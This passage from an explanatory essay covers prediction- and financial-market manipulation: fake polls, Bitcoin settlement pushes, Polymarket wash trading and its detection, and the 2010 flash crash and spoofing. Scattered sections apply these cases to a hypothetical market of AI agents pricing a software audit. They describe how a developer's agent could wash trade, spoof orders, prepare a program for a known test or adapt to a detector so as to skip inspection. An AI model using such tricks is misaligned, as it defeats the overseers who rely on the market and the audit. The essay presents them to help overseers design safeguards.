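A manipulator can also persuade other people to do the buying. In August 2026, a company calling itself Median Strategies published three election polls that it had made up. One showed Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, about 12 points ahead of her challenger Nithya Raman. Bass shared that poll on social media, and the *California Post* covered it. On 17 August the company admitted to the *Los Angeles Times* that the numbers were false.

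The immediate effect on prices was small. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the Kalshi price of a Bass victory rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes. On Polymarket, roughly twenty accounts traded thousands of contracts in her favour six minutes after the poll appeared on social media, which was unusual for a market where the typical trade that week had been under $10. The other two polls, on the races for governor in Wisconsin and Nevada, had no noticeable effect on prices on either exchange.

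Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, followed the prices for longer. The Polymarket price was about 61 cents on the day before the poll and reached 70 cents early on 17 August, before the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the false poll. Kalshi's price peaked at 67.2 cents and fell after the exposure. Dayen compares this to a pump-and-dump scheme, in which a fraudster buys a little-traded share, spreads false good news about it, and sells to the people who believe the news. He concedes that the trading records show no obvious large purchase followed by a sale. The Polymarket price also rose over several days, so traders may have been reacting to other news, and, unlike on Manifold, there was no untouched market for comparison.

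NPR concluded that the hoax may not have been an attempt to rig the markets. The 21-year-old man behind it called it a social experiment. He had a Kalshi account, but two people with direct knowledge of his trades said he had placed no bets on the races in his polls. A Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there, but this is weaker evidence because Polymarket's overseas platform lets people trade anonymously.

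Kalshi's spokesman called election markets "a filter for misinformation" and said they had barely reacted. Two of the three polls did not move prices, which seems to support him, but those two drew little attention, whereas the mayor had promoted the third. Prices may have stayed still because few traders had heard of the two polls, rather than because traders recognized them as false.

The thin trading would also have limited the profit from a pump-and-dump scheme. Dayen found one bet of $6,000 on Bass around the time of the poll. At 61 cents, that sum buys about 9,800 contracts, which are worth roughly $885 more at 70 cents. To collect that gain, the holder would have to sell them all in a market of ten-dollar trades, and the selling would push the price back down. A manipulator whose reward comes from outside the market, such as a candidate who wants publicity, would not need to sell the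 contracts.

A true report of a mistaken poll can have the same effect. A campaign worker in a southern state told NPR (2026) that they had heard of an unpublished poll putting their own candidate far ahead. The campaign's internal figures disagreed, and the worker doubted the poll. The worker and others still bought contracts, and made money when the poll came out and the price rose. These informed traders helped push the price away from what they believed because they were betting on the next price, not on the election. An AI agent that knows a program is faulty could do the same if it expects a mistaken but favourable review tomorrow and can sell before the full audit.

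Some critics think election prices add little information to the polls. David Crowley was a long shot in both the polls and Kalshi's market for the Wisconsin primary, and he won. One upset is weak evidence, since long shots sometimes win even in a well-calibrated market. The broader worry is that traders who rely on the same polls will make the same mistake. Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, told KQED that the wisdom of crowds fails when people's errors are correlated.

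### Moving the number that settles the contract

A trader can also manipulate a market by changing the outcome instead of other traders' opinions. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, David Dai and Ruizhe Jia of Stanford and Shihao Yu of Singapore Management University studied a Polymarket contract on the price of Bitcoin. It pays one dollar if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its opening price, and nothing otherwise. Polymarket launched it on 12 February 2026, and a new window opens every five minutes, day and night.

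Until August, Polymarket settled the contract on a single reading from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. A manipulator can move the combined price with a large order on just the biggest exchange, Binance, because traders who exploit price differences keep prices on the exchanges within a few hundredths of a per cent of one another.

Because the contract pays all or nothing, a very small push to Bitcoin's price can be valuable. Suppose a trader holds 20,000 contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises, and ten seconds before the close Bitcoin is $5 below its opening price, so the contracts are about to become worthless. If buying 20 bitcoins lifts the price by $10 until the close, the contracts pay $20,000. Even if the rise then reverses, the trader loses at most $200 on the bitcoins, plus fees.

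Dai, Jia and Yu found several signs of such trading on Binance:

- Net order flow, meaning purchases minus sales, was about 50 per cent larger in the last ten seconds of a window than before any of these contracts existed.
- The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the 6 per cent of windows where the contract was priced near even just before the close, which is where a push matters most.
- Part of the price movement disappeared within ten seconds, about a quarter of it in the near-even windows and a tenth in the others. A movement that reflected real news should have lasted.

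They then classified as manipulated the 10 per cent of windows with the most unusual late order flow, about 1,600. In ordinary windows, a side with a 90 to 100 per cent chance just before the close lost 1 per cent of the time. In the manipulated windows, such a side lost 34 per cent of the time when the late orders ran against it. Manipulated windows were more common at night and at weekends, when less money trades on Binance and the same order moves the price further.

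The study identifies 821 of the roughly 243,000 accounts that traded the contract as likely manipulators. Over two months, they made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the rest, while small traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows. These profit figures are weaker evidence than the order flow, because Dai, Jia and Yu selected the accounts by their profits in those same windows, and some of the 821 may have been lucky. The late orders came in a burst at the end of the window and overturned even nearly certain outcomes. Hedging, an innocent explanation, fits this pattern poorly. A firm that has sold the contract may buy Bitcoin to offset its risk, but it would normally build up that hedge during the window, and it has almost nothing to hedge once the outcome is nearly certain.

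In their model of the two markets, the practice survives even when everyone knows about it. Market makers on the Bitcoin exchange know that a late purchase may come from a manipulator, so they raise the price less in response. A manipulator who pushed the price in every window would therefore have little effect, and profits most by pushing it only some of the time. The market makers' caution also hurts honest buyers of the contract, who collect less often because real news in their favour now moves the closing price less. Hanson and Oprea argue that other traders can profit from a manipulator's orders by finding out the truth, but here the manipulator changes the fact on which the bet depends, and the price of Bitcoin itself becomes less informative.

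The proposed remedy is a longer window or an averaged price. A longer window gives ordinary trading more time to move the price well away from the threshold. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract followed the same settlement rule, but late order flow around it rose by only about 7 per cent and had no detectable effect on the price. On 7 August 2026, after press coverage of the study's first version, Polymarket began to settle these contracts on an average price. From 14 August, the average for the five-minute contract covered its last 60 seconds. With this average, a ten-second push has about one sixth of its earlier effect on the settlement price. The unusual order flow largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer changed who won.

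Profits fell as well. The same method identifies 921 accounts for the 79 days before the change. Those accounts made $7.4 million in manipulated windows over that period and $8,000 in the 79 days after the change. Some decline was likely anyway, because accounts chosen for past profits include lucky ones, but luck alone would hardly explain a drop this large.

In 2024 some Polymarket traders complained of a similar trick with an election price. A side contract that expired on 6 September paid out according to that day's price in the main presidential market. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* reports accusations that wealthy traders placed large orders in the main market to win a pot of $4 million in the side market. Winning the side bet only required holding the main market's price at the right level for a short time, whoever went on to win the election.

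The company that skips an early inspection when the price of its audit contract is above 0.80 creates the same incentive, because a developer who wants to avoid the inspection benefits from a high price, as if they held a side contract on it. Averaging the price over a period would make a brief push less useful, but the period has to be long compared with the time traders take to correct a false price. Sixty seconds was enough for Bitcoin, but in a market as slow as most of those on Manifold, even a weekly average would contain most of the distortion. The audit also needs protection. If the contract depends on one test at a known time, an agent may be able to prepare the program for it, so several checks at unannounced times would be harder to influence.

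### How few traders set the price

On Polymarket, 1 per cent of accounts held 68 per cent of the betting on the 2026 midterm elections in August, and ten accounts made up 17 per cent of the congressional volume, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026). The true concentration may be higher, since one person can control several accounts. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* states that more than half of the accounts that bet on the midterms lost money.

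Traders who bet heavily are not necessarily well informed, however. In a 2026 study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Jensen and Howard Kung judged about 3 per cent of the accounts to be skilled. They attributed to these accounts most of the price discovery, meaning the movement of prices towards the eventual outcome. On this evidence, the exchange's accuracy owes more to an informed minority than to averaging the opinions of a large crowd.

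Separating skill from luck is difficult with so many accounts. If all 1.72 million had made ten even bets by tossing a coin, about 1,680 would have won all ten. Researchers therefore need to compare an account's profits with what chance alone would produce. One way is to keep the size and timing of its bets and repeatedly choose the sides at random. An account that earns more than nearly all of its random versions is probably skilled, although with this many accounts, some lucky ones will pass even a strict test.

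Such a test also cannot distinguish a trader who knows the outcome from one who causes it. The Bitcoin manipulators would look highly skilled, and so would a US soldier who, according to prosecutors, made more than $400,000 on Polymarket using classified information about the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The soldier's bets at least moved the price closer to the truth. Julian Vogel, a finance professor, told KQED that a market needs such insiders to be a "truth machine".

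The skilled 3 per cent of 1.72 million accounts number more than 50,000, so a popular contract can easily attract some of them, but an obscure one may attract none. If 20 traders were drawn at random from all the accounts, the chance that none of them was skilled would be about 54 per cent. Traders don't choose contracts at random, and the chance is probably higher in a thin market because skilled traders earn more where there is more money to win.

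A market that depends on a few informed traders will sometimes look manipulated even when it is working properly. Fortune (2024) reported that one French trader used four Polymarket accounts to bet a total of $45 million on Trump before the 2024 presidential election. A few days later, Fortune noted that some reports had accused him of manipulating the odds, while Polymarket said he had "extensive trading experience" and no bad intent. Trump won, and the trader stood to gain more than $47 million, according to Fortune.

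The way he traded is better evidence of his motive than one correct bet, since a manipulator can also be lucky. He split his purchases into many small orders, probably to stop the price from rising before he had finished buying. A trader who wants to profit from the outcome has good reason to hide his buying, while one who wants a headline gains from a visible jump like the one in the Mahan contract. But a patient manipulator could also use small orders and several accounts to make one person's buying look like agreement among many traders.

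If Polymarket had frozen the French trader's accounts in October 2024, it would have removed a bet that proved right. An overseer who sees one agent buying heavily must also decide whether to freeze its account, and can't tell from the price whether the agent has read the program or works for its developer. But an overseer who runs the market can require each agent to trade through a single identified account and to declare any interest in the decision. Polymarket's overseas platform did not require either.

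## Wash trading on Polymarket

Polymarket's overseas platform does not check identities, so one person can open thousands of accounts there and wash trade between them. Polymarket settles its trades on a public ledger, which shows the two accounts in every trade but not who owns them. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined all 67.7 million order-book trades between November 2022 and 12 October 2025, and classified 24.2 per cent of the shares traded as likely wash trading.

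### How the method finds groups of accounts

A wash trader who wants a lot of volume from a little money has to sell soon after buying to reuse the money. Quick selling alone is weak evidence of wash trading, though. In the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, an earlier exchange, two of the largest traders closed more than half of their positions within the same second, but they were exploiting price differences between contracts.

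The better clue is whom an account trades with. Honest traders on an order book don't choose their partners, so over time they deal with many kinds of people. A wash trader sends two matching orders in quick succession, priced between the best bid and the best offer, so that two of its own accounts meet. Its accounts therefore form a nearly closed group that seldom trades with outsiders. The method looks for such groups in four steps:

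1. Each account receives a starting score, which is the fraction of its volume that lies in markets where it closed a position at least once. Closing a position means cutting it by at least 99.5 per cent from its peak.
2. Each account's new score is the average of two numbers: its own starting score, and the current scores of its trading partners, weighted by how much it traded with each.
3. The second step repeats until the scores stop changing, which took 12 rounds on the Polymarket data.
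4. In each market, the researchers look for a threshold between 0.80 and 0.99 that best separates high-scoring accounts from the rest. They flag a trade if both accounts score at or above the threshold. If outsiders take part in more than 10 per cent of the high scorers' trading at every threshold, they flag nothing in that market.

If sᵢ is the starting score of account i, and bᵢⱼ is the fraction of its volume that it trades with account j, the second step is

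xᵢ ← ½ ( sᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ xⱼ )

In an example with five accounts, A and B have the same owner and trade 950 shares with each other. C is an honest market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell all day and earns the difference between the two prices. C happens to intercept 50 shares from A and 50 from B, and trades 450 shares each with D and E, who hold their contracts until resolution. A, B and C close their positions and start at 1, while D and E start at 0.

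| Account | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (same owner) | 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.986 |
| C (market maker) | 1 | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.709 |
| D and E (buy and hold) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.354 |

C starts with the same score as the wash traders, A and B, but loses much of it because nine tenths of its trading is with people who hold their shares. A and B keep almost all of their scores. Of the 1,050 shares traded that involve A or B, 100 (9.5 per cent) went to or from C. That is just inside the limit, so the method flags only the 950 shares traded between A and B.

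Suppose that D and E also sell before resolution. All five accounts start at 1, so every average is also 1, and the method flags every trade, including C's honest ones. Quick traders who deal mainly with other quick traders can therefore look like accounts with one owner. Sirolly and colleagues reduce this risk by scoring each account on all its markets together. Two strangers might open and close positions against each other by chance in one thin market, but they are unlikely to do so in every market they trade.

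### How much volume was fake, and when

Detected wash trading began to rise in July 2024 and peaked at nearly 60 per cent of weekly volume in December 2024. It stayed common until late April 2025, fell below 5 per cent in May, and climbed back to about 20 per cent in the first week of October. The spring decline may mean that Polymarket acted against wash traders, or that they changed their methods to avoid detection.

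The differences between kinds of market were large:

| Category | Flagged share of all volume | Highest week | Week beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 45% | 90% | 21 October 2024 |
| Elections | 17% | 95% | 24 March 2025 |
| Politics | 12% | 60% | 23 December 2024 |
| Crypto | 3% | 21% | 6 October 2025 |

Fewer than 10 per cent of markets contained any flagged trades. The study flagged 14 per cent of its 1.26 million accounts, or roughly 176,000, because wash trades made up more than half of each account's volume. The largest group it identified had 109,142 accounts, so the number of accounts can be as misleading as the number of shares.

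There is no list of proven wash trades to check these estimates against, and the total depends on the threshold. A fixed threshold of 0.99 flags 18.0 per cent of volume, and one of 0.90 flags 29.2 per cent. Other evidence suggests that most of the flagged trades were not genuine. Even at 0.80, the method flags almost nothing before June 2024, although market makers and quick traders were already active. The scores do not use time or price, yet 44 per cent of the high-scoring accounts that closed positions typically did so within a minute, compared with 6 per cent of low-scoring ones.

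Payments between accounts provide stronger evidence. Sirolly and colleagues traced the starting money of 1,028 accounts to one account, fengchu, which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others. From that initial sum of about $30,000, the group produced $407 million of trading, almost all of it in sports markets. In the week of 28 October 2024, the group accounted for 70 per cent of the money traded on sports. The method flagged 99.9 per cent of the trades within the group.

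The method also misses some groups entirely. An account called monasa repeated the same cycle 280 times in a few hours, selling 12,000 shares to three partners and buying them back, with new partners each time. It always kept at least 3,000 shares, so it never closed its position, and the method flagged none of its group's trades.

The 2024 presidential election is the hardest case. Fortune reported at the time that Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, had concluded that about a third of the volume in the presidential market was likely wash trading. The firm compared each account's purchases with its sales, and its holdings with its trading volume. Sirolly and colleagues flag nothing in the main contracts on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, but only because no threshold separated a suspicious group from everyone else. The contracts may still have included wash trading, since a wash trader's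 orders in such a busy market match with those of many unrelated traders, which can make the wash trader harder to distinguish.

Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, is among the critics who call claims of manipulation exaggerated or politically driven, according to TokenPost. Political motives would not change the trading records, which anyone can check. The charge of exaggeration is stronger, because the 24.2 per cent figure counts shares, not money. A contract on Nicolae Ciucă winning Romania's 2024 presidential election was the fifth-largest market in Polymarket's history by shares traded, but traders paid only $2.6 million for its 326.5 million shares. The method flags 98.5 per cent of that volume, and such cheap shares weigh heavily in the total.

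### Why anyone would fake volume

Cheap shares were popular because Polymarket put a dollar sign in front of the number of shares traded. A person who bought a million shares at a tenth of a cent paid $1,000 but added "$1,000,000" to the displayed volume.

The most likely reward was a token, a new cryptocurrency that a company gives to its past users, often according to how much they have traded. The Information reported in September 2024 that Polymarket was considering one, and Polymarket confirmed the plan in October 2025. The timing fits only loosely, because detected wash trading was already rising two months before the first report. Its early growth must have come from rumours, guesses based on what other crypto companies had done, or another motive. Publicity is one such motive, since Polymarket's home page ranks markets by their volume over the past 24 hours.

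Faking volume also cost very little. Polymarket didn't check identities, so extra accounts were easy to open, and it charged no trading fees. A group of 200 accounts whose names began with "MAY" traded $113 million and lost $57.86 in total. A 0.1% fee would have raised that cost to about $113,000. An honest trader who bought $100 of contracts to correct a price would hardly notice the 10-cent fee.

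### What wash trading does to the price

On 16 November 2024, two of the MAY accounts spent half an hour trading a contract on the size of the Republican victory in Pennsylvania. They passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times at 98.3 cents, for a total of about 656,000 shares. Other people made only two trades in that time. The trades between the two accounts greatly increased the volume but didn't move the price. Yash Kanoria, one of the four researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market".

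The price in a wash-traded market may be accurate, but the wash volume is no reason to trust it more. Genuine volume is some reason, since prices in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment recovered faster in markets with recent trading, where people were paying attention. One owner was on both sides when 656,000 shares traded at 98.3 cents, and had nothing at risk, though an observer might have assumed that hundreds of people had staked money on that price. If somebody had then pushed the price to 90 cents, there would have been no more traders to correct it than before the wash trades.

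In a thin market, wash trades can also move the most recent price. On 8 December 2024, three linked accounts traded a contract on whether the American footballer Chop Robinson would win an award for new players. The contract had traded only twice before. Over sixteen minutes, the accounts traded No shares with one another at 94.9 cents, then 98.4 and finally 94.4, while nobody else traded. They could choose any price between the best bid and the best offer.

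That gap would let a developer deceive the company that skips its early inspection when the audit contract trades above 80 cents. Suppose the best bid is 60 cents and the best offer is 90. The developer uses two accounts to trade with itself at 85 cents, which puts the last traded price above the threshold. This costs nothing, whereas pushing the price to 0.8 in the earlier LMSR example lost the manipulator about $22 on average. An overseer who uses an order book should therefore look at the standing bids and offers instead of the last trade. A false bid at 85 cents is riskier because any agent that knows the program is faulty can sell to the developer at that price.

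### Trading after the votes were in

In October 2026, Wired reported that two election markets on Polymarket, one on Ethiopia and one on Romania, had generated more than $600 million in volume (summarized in Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended*, 2026). Most of the activity was in contracts on long shots who lost. Researchers linked $284 million of questionable trades to the Ethiopian election, and in some periods they flagged 99.6 per cent of the volume in a Romanian market.

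Late trading is not suspicious in itself. The Ethiopian contracts pay out only once a prime minister has been sworn in, and they can stay open until the end of 2028, according to Struct's *Next Prime Minister of Ethiopia?*, a page on a site that displays Polymarket trades. A holder may want to sell early to free up money, and a buyer at 99 cents may be willing to wait to earn the last cent. But these reasons explain modest trading in the winner's contract better than hundreds of millions in the losers'.

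The individual trades look much like those in the Columbia study. Struct lists a series of trades, each for 5,100 shares, in the contract on the opposition politician Berhanu Nega. One account bought Yes at 0.3 cents while another bought No at 99.7 cents, so together they put up $5,100. Both then sold, recovered nearly all their money and started again. Each round trip adds 10,200 shares to the volume, so about 28,000 round trips would produce 284 million.

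People would consult the price of the contract on Abiy Ahmed, the sitting prime minister and favourite, but that contract traded far less. At one point, Struct showed only $3,000 of volume in it, from 70 traders. Orrery, another site that tracks these markets, listed $2.1 million of trading in 24 hours across the 33 Ethiopian contracts, $363 of it in Abiy's. The average price change over that day was 0.0 points. Yet a copy of Polymarket's *Next Prime Minister of Ethiopia?* (2026) page, which gives Abiy a 95 per cent chance, says that $276.2 million in volume "reflects strong engagement from the Polymarket community" and helps to support the odds.

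The $600 million figure needs the same caution as the 24.2 per cent. The Romanian part probably counts mostly shares rather than dollars spent, since Ciucă's contract and one on another long shot, Hunor Kelemen, together account for 407 million shares that cost only $2.9 million. The Ethiopian part may be closer to real turnover, because pairs of accounts like those in the Berhanu contract spend a full dollar per share on each purchase, but in both cases the same small sums were traded many times.

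Polymarket told Wired that it had "immediately flagged" the Ethiopian activity and blocked the accounts. It did not explain why the trades had gone on for months.

### Detecting wash trades among AI agents

In a market of AI agents, one operator could run many accounts as easily as the owner of the MAY accounts did. The Columbia method would not transfer directly, because it depends on seeing who trades with whom. Under the LMSR, every agent trades only with the formula, so there are no closed groups to find. An operator who buys shares and sells them back to create volume looks the same as an honest agent that changed its mind.

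An order book would restore the network of trades, but the network would be small. With five agents, everyone soon trades with everyone else, and a closed group has few outsiders to avoid. Agents that care more about the next price than the audit will tend to sell before resolution, and if all of them do, every score is 1, as in the example with D and E. An overseer with only one contract also can't check whether two agents that trade heavily with each other do so in other markets. It would help to run the same agents in many markets before drawing any conclusion from their scores.

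Honest copies of one language model could be mistaken for wash traders. Sirolly and colleagues recognized some groups by their similar names, volumes and starting dates, but copies that work for unrelated owners might also start on the same day, trade in the same amounts and react to news in the same second. However, copies that read the same evidence will usually want to be on the same side, so they have little reason to take opposite sides of a trade, as wash traders must. Two copies that repeatedly trade with each other at a steady price, without any news, are therefore more suspicious than two that always buy together. Even repeated trading of this kind is not proof, because one owner may have told its copy to act as a market maker, or the two copies may have received different information.

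But the overseer can collect evidence that the Columbia researchers lacked. It can require identified accounts and record who funds each agent and who pays for its computing. It can also test the detector in a trial market where some agents come from operators known to be independent and some pairs are instructed to wash trade, then count the wash trades it misses and the legitimate trades it wrongly flags. Cao and colleagues ran a similar test in 2016, planting artificial wash trades among real orders for seven stocks.

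Wash traders would adapt to any detector the overseer used. An agent could copy monasa's trick of keeping a few shares, or find a better one by trial and error if trading is free. Sirolly and colleagues suggest relying less on volume and more on open interest, the number of contracts outstanding, because traders can't inflate it without limit by reusing the same money. An operator can still inflate it somewhat by holding, for example, 10,000 Yes and 10,000 No shares through two accounts. This leaves it with no stake in the result, and locking up the $10,000 for the month before the audit costs only about $42 at 5 per cent annual interest. The overseer would have to subtract each operator's No shares from its Yes shares, which again requires knowing which accounts belong to whom.

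## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, a trading program set its selling speed by the volume in one of the world's busiest futures markets. That volume was genuine, unlike the volume wash traders created on Polymarket, but it was a poor guide to how fast the program could sell. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news about the companies or the economy could explain either movement.

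### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000, and traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock exchanges, reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes that report at length. Prices had already been falling that day, and offers to buy were getting scarcer.

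At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and finished in about 20 minutes. According to the joint report, the company had needed more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts on an occasion within the previous twelve months.

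High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought cheap E-minis and sold the shares in the index, which spread the fall to the stock exchanges.

The price of the E-mini fell by 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44. High-frequency traders then began to sell what they had bought, largely to one another. The joint report found that in the 14 seconds ending at 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds. By 2:45:28, amid record selling, the E-mini had become a thin market. The remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of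 the day. At its average pace, Waddell & Reed's program alone sold 1,050 contracts every 24 seconds.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The sell program kept running until about 2:51 and sold more contracts after the halt (about 40,000) than before it (about 35,000). The price therefore recovered because buyers returned, not because the program stopped selling.

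Individual shares reached their most extreme prices after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms that usually quoted prices for shares had withdrawn, so orders with no price limit traded against the best quotes left, however bad. Some of these quotes were placeholders that nobody had expected to be used. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and were back at $39.51 by 2:50, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were close to normal again.

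### Sixteen accounts among fifteen thousand

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each account. They looked for middlemen, meaning accounts that bought and sold all day but held little at any time. On average, a middleman's end-of-day position could not exceed 5 per cent of its trading volume, and its position during the day had to stay within an even narrower range. Out of more than 15,000 accounts, the researchers called the 16 most active middlemen "High Frequency Traders" and the other middlemen "Market Makers".

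| | High Frequency Traders | Market Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts active on an average day, 3–5 May | 15 | 189 |
| Share of volume, 3–5 May | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of volume, 6 May | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| Largest combined holding, in contracts | about 4,000 | about 1,500 |
| Trading pattern changed during the fall | no change detected | yes |

The last row comes from comparing each group's second-by-second purchases and sales with recent price changes. The researchers estimated this relationship on the three earlier days and tested whether it changed during the crash. The test detected no change for the High Frequency Traders.

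The fast traders kept to the same limits as on any other day, so they could not buy as much as the market needed. While the price fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Both groups of middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so even at their limit they could have absorbed less than a fifth of the difference. Arbitrageurs and other opportunistic traders took most of the rest.

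They also actively took other traders' standing offers. On the three ordinary days, they accounted for 34 per cent of the purchases from standing offers at the best price, but 58 per cent of the last hundred contracts bought before that price rose. They seem to have noticed when an offer was out of date and taken it before its owner could cancel. This is profitable and brings information into the price quickly, but it adds nothing to the supply of patient buyers.

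Whether these traders made the crash worse is less settled than many accounts suggest. In the 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. Aldridge cites the published version for the same view, but that version is more cautious. It reports that the traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts just before the halt, as the price fell much further, but it avoids causal claims because prices and holdings affect each other. The joint report drew on an early version of the same research, so it does not independently support either version.

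### How volume misled the sell program

Selling a fixed share of volume is normally a sensible way to hide a large order, because a few more sales should have little effect on the price when many people are trading. It fails when much of the volume is the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

Suppose other traders produce B contracts of volume per minute that have nothing to do with the program, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times before it reaches somebody who keeps it. If Vₜ is the total volume in minute t, then

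Vₜ = B + 0.09 · m · Vₜ₋₁

and if 0.09 · m is less than 1, volume settles at B / (1 − 0.09m). With B = 15,000 and m = 1, this is about 16,500 contracts, and the program sells some 1,480 of them per minute. With m = 6, volume settles at 32,600 and the program sells 2,930 per minute. Its sales have almost doubled, although no additional long-term buyer has appeared. If each contract changes hands twelve times, volume never settles, and the program sells more every minute until the order is finished.

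These values of B and m are only illustrations, but the real rate was in this range. Selling 35,000 contracts in about 13 minutes at 9 per cent of volume implies total volume of just under 30,000 contracts per minute. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, compared trades between middlemen to a tennis rally and purchases by long-term holders to the point itself. In remarks quoted by Themis Trading, a brokerage firm, he concluded that "high trading volume is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity".

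The number of contracts that traders were willing to buy near the current price would have been a better guide, and the exchange published it continuously. A program that also had a price limit would have stopped selling. Some observers doubt that Waddell & Reed's order caused the crash. The data firm Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, and so never pushed the price down. But the economists Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained the company's trading records, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which sell at the best price available.

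Unlike the wash traders on Polymarket, the middlemen were separate firms with their own money at risk, so a detector of wash trading would have found nothing. Honest AI agents that repeatedly trade the same audit contract among themselves could mislead an overseer in the same way.

### Navinder Sarao's cancelled orders

Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, was also giving other traders false information about supply. He was placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. If the number of contracts offered for sale suddenly exceeds the number buyers want, other traders and their programs expect the price to fall, and their own sales can make it fall.

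The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) explains how Navinder Sarao made money from false sell orders. He sold contracts, placed the false orders, and bought the contracts back once the price had dropped. If he sold 1,000 contracts and the price fell by half an index point, he made $25,000.

A spoofer risks having the false orders filled. Sarao's main program reduced this risk by placing about five large sell orders at successive prices, all at least two price steps above the best offer, and moving them within half a second whenever that offer moved. Another program let him place false orders at the best price. The exchange fills orders at the same price in order of arrival, so whenever someone joined the queue behind him, the program added one contract to his order, which sent it to the back.

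On 6 May, Nav Sarao switched on the main program about 14 times, and while it ran, its orders made up more than 20 per cent of all offers to sell. The CFTC (2015) alleged that the program ran for over two hours immediately before the steep fall, with orders worth close to $200 million, and contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor who gave evidence for the regulator, agreed, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*.

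Aldrich and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that the spoofing caused the crash. They examined the whole order book, millisecond by millisecond, and confirmed that sell offers had accumulated in the hour before. But the excess offers were well above the best price, and on the days studied, an excess there had almost no relationship with later price movements. They think the unsettled market and Waddell & Reed's order together are enough to explain the crash.

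His record supports them. He used the main program roughly 3,650 times over about five years, including on the two days before the crash, and no other use preceded a similar crash. He gained about $2,650 per use, equal to a one-step price change on some 210 contracts. Profits are only a rough measure of how far he moved the price, but these suggest small movements.

Still, the finding about distant orders does not clear him completely. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), on days that included 6 May he also repeatedly placed and cancelled orders for 188 or 289 contracts only one or two steps from the best price. On average, about 500 contracts were on offer at the best price, so other traders could hardly have overlooked orders of that size. Aldrich and colleagues also concede that some programs may have reacted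 even to the distant orders, since nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked.

Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016, although the spoofing charge concerned a day in March 2014. In a settlement announced at the same time, he admitted the CFTC's allegations and accepted that he had manipulated the price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010 (CFTC, 2016). His admission is good evidence that he moved the price that day, but poor evidence about the cause of the crash, because he was in no better position than anyone else to know it. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors had praised his help with other cases (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

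Spoofing weakens the earlier advice that an overseer should look at standing offers instead of the last trade. A developer could place large bids for the audit contract a few cents below the best one and cancel them whenever the price came near. The overseer could require every order to stand for a minimum time, so the developer would risk having to buy at those prices. This problem does not arise under the LMSR, which has no standing orders to fake.

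### The losses of August 2007

Prices can also move without news when many traders hold the same positions. In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used statistical models to choose shares lost large sums. Most bet on some shares and against others in equal amounts, so a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly have affected them.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could not see what the funds held, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind, which buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and bets against the best. It lost 1.2 per cent on 7 August, 2.8 per cent on the 8th and 2.9 per cent on the 9th, then gained 5.9 per cent on the 10th. A fund that had borrowed to quadruple its positions would have lost more than a quarter of its capital in the first three days.

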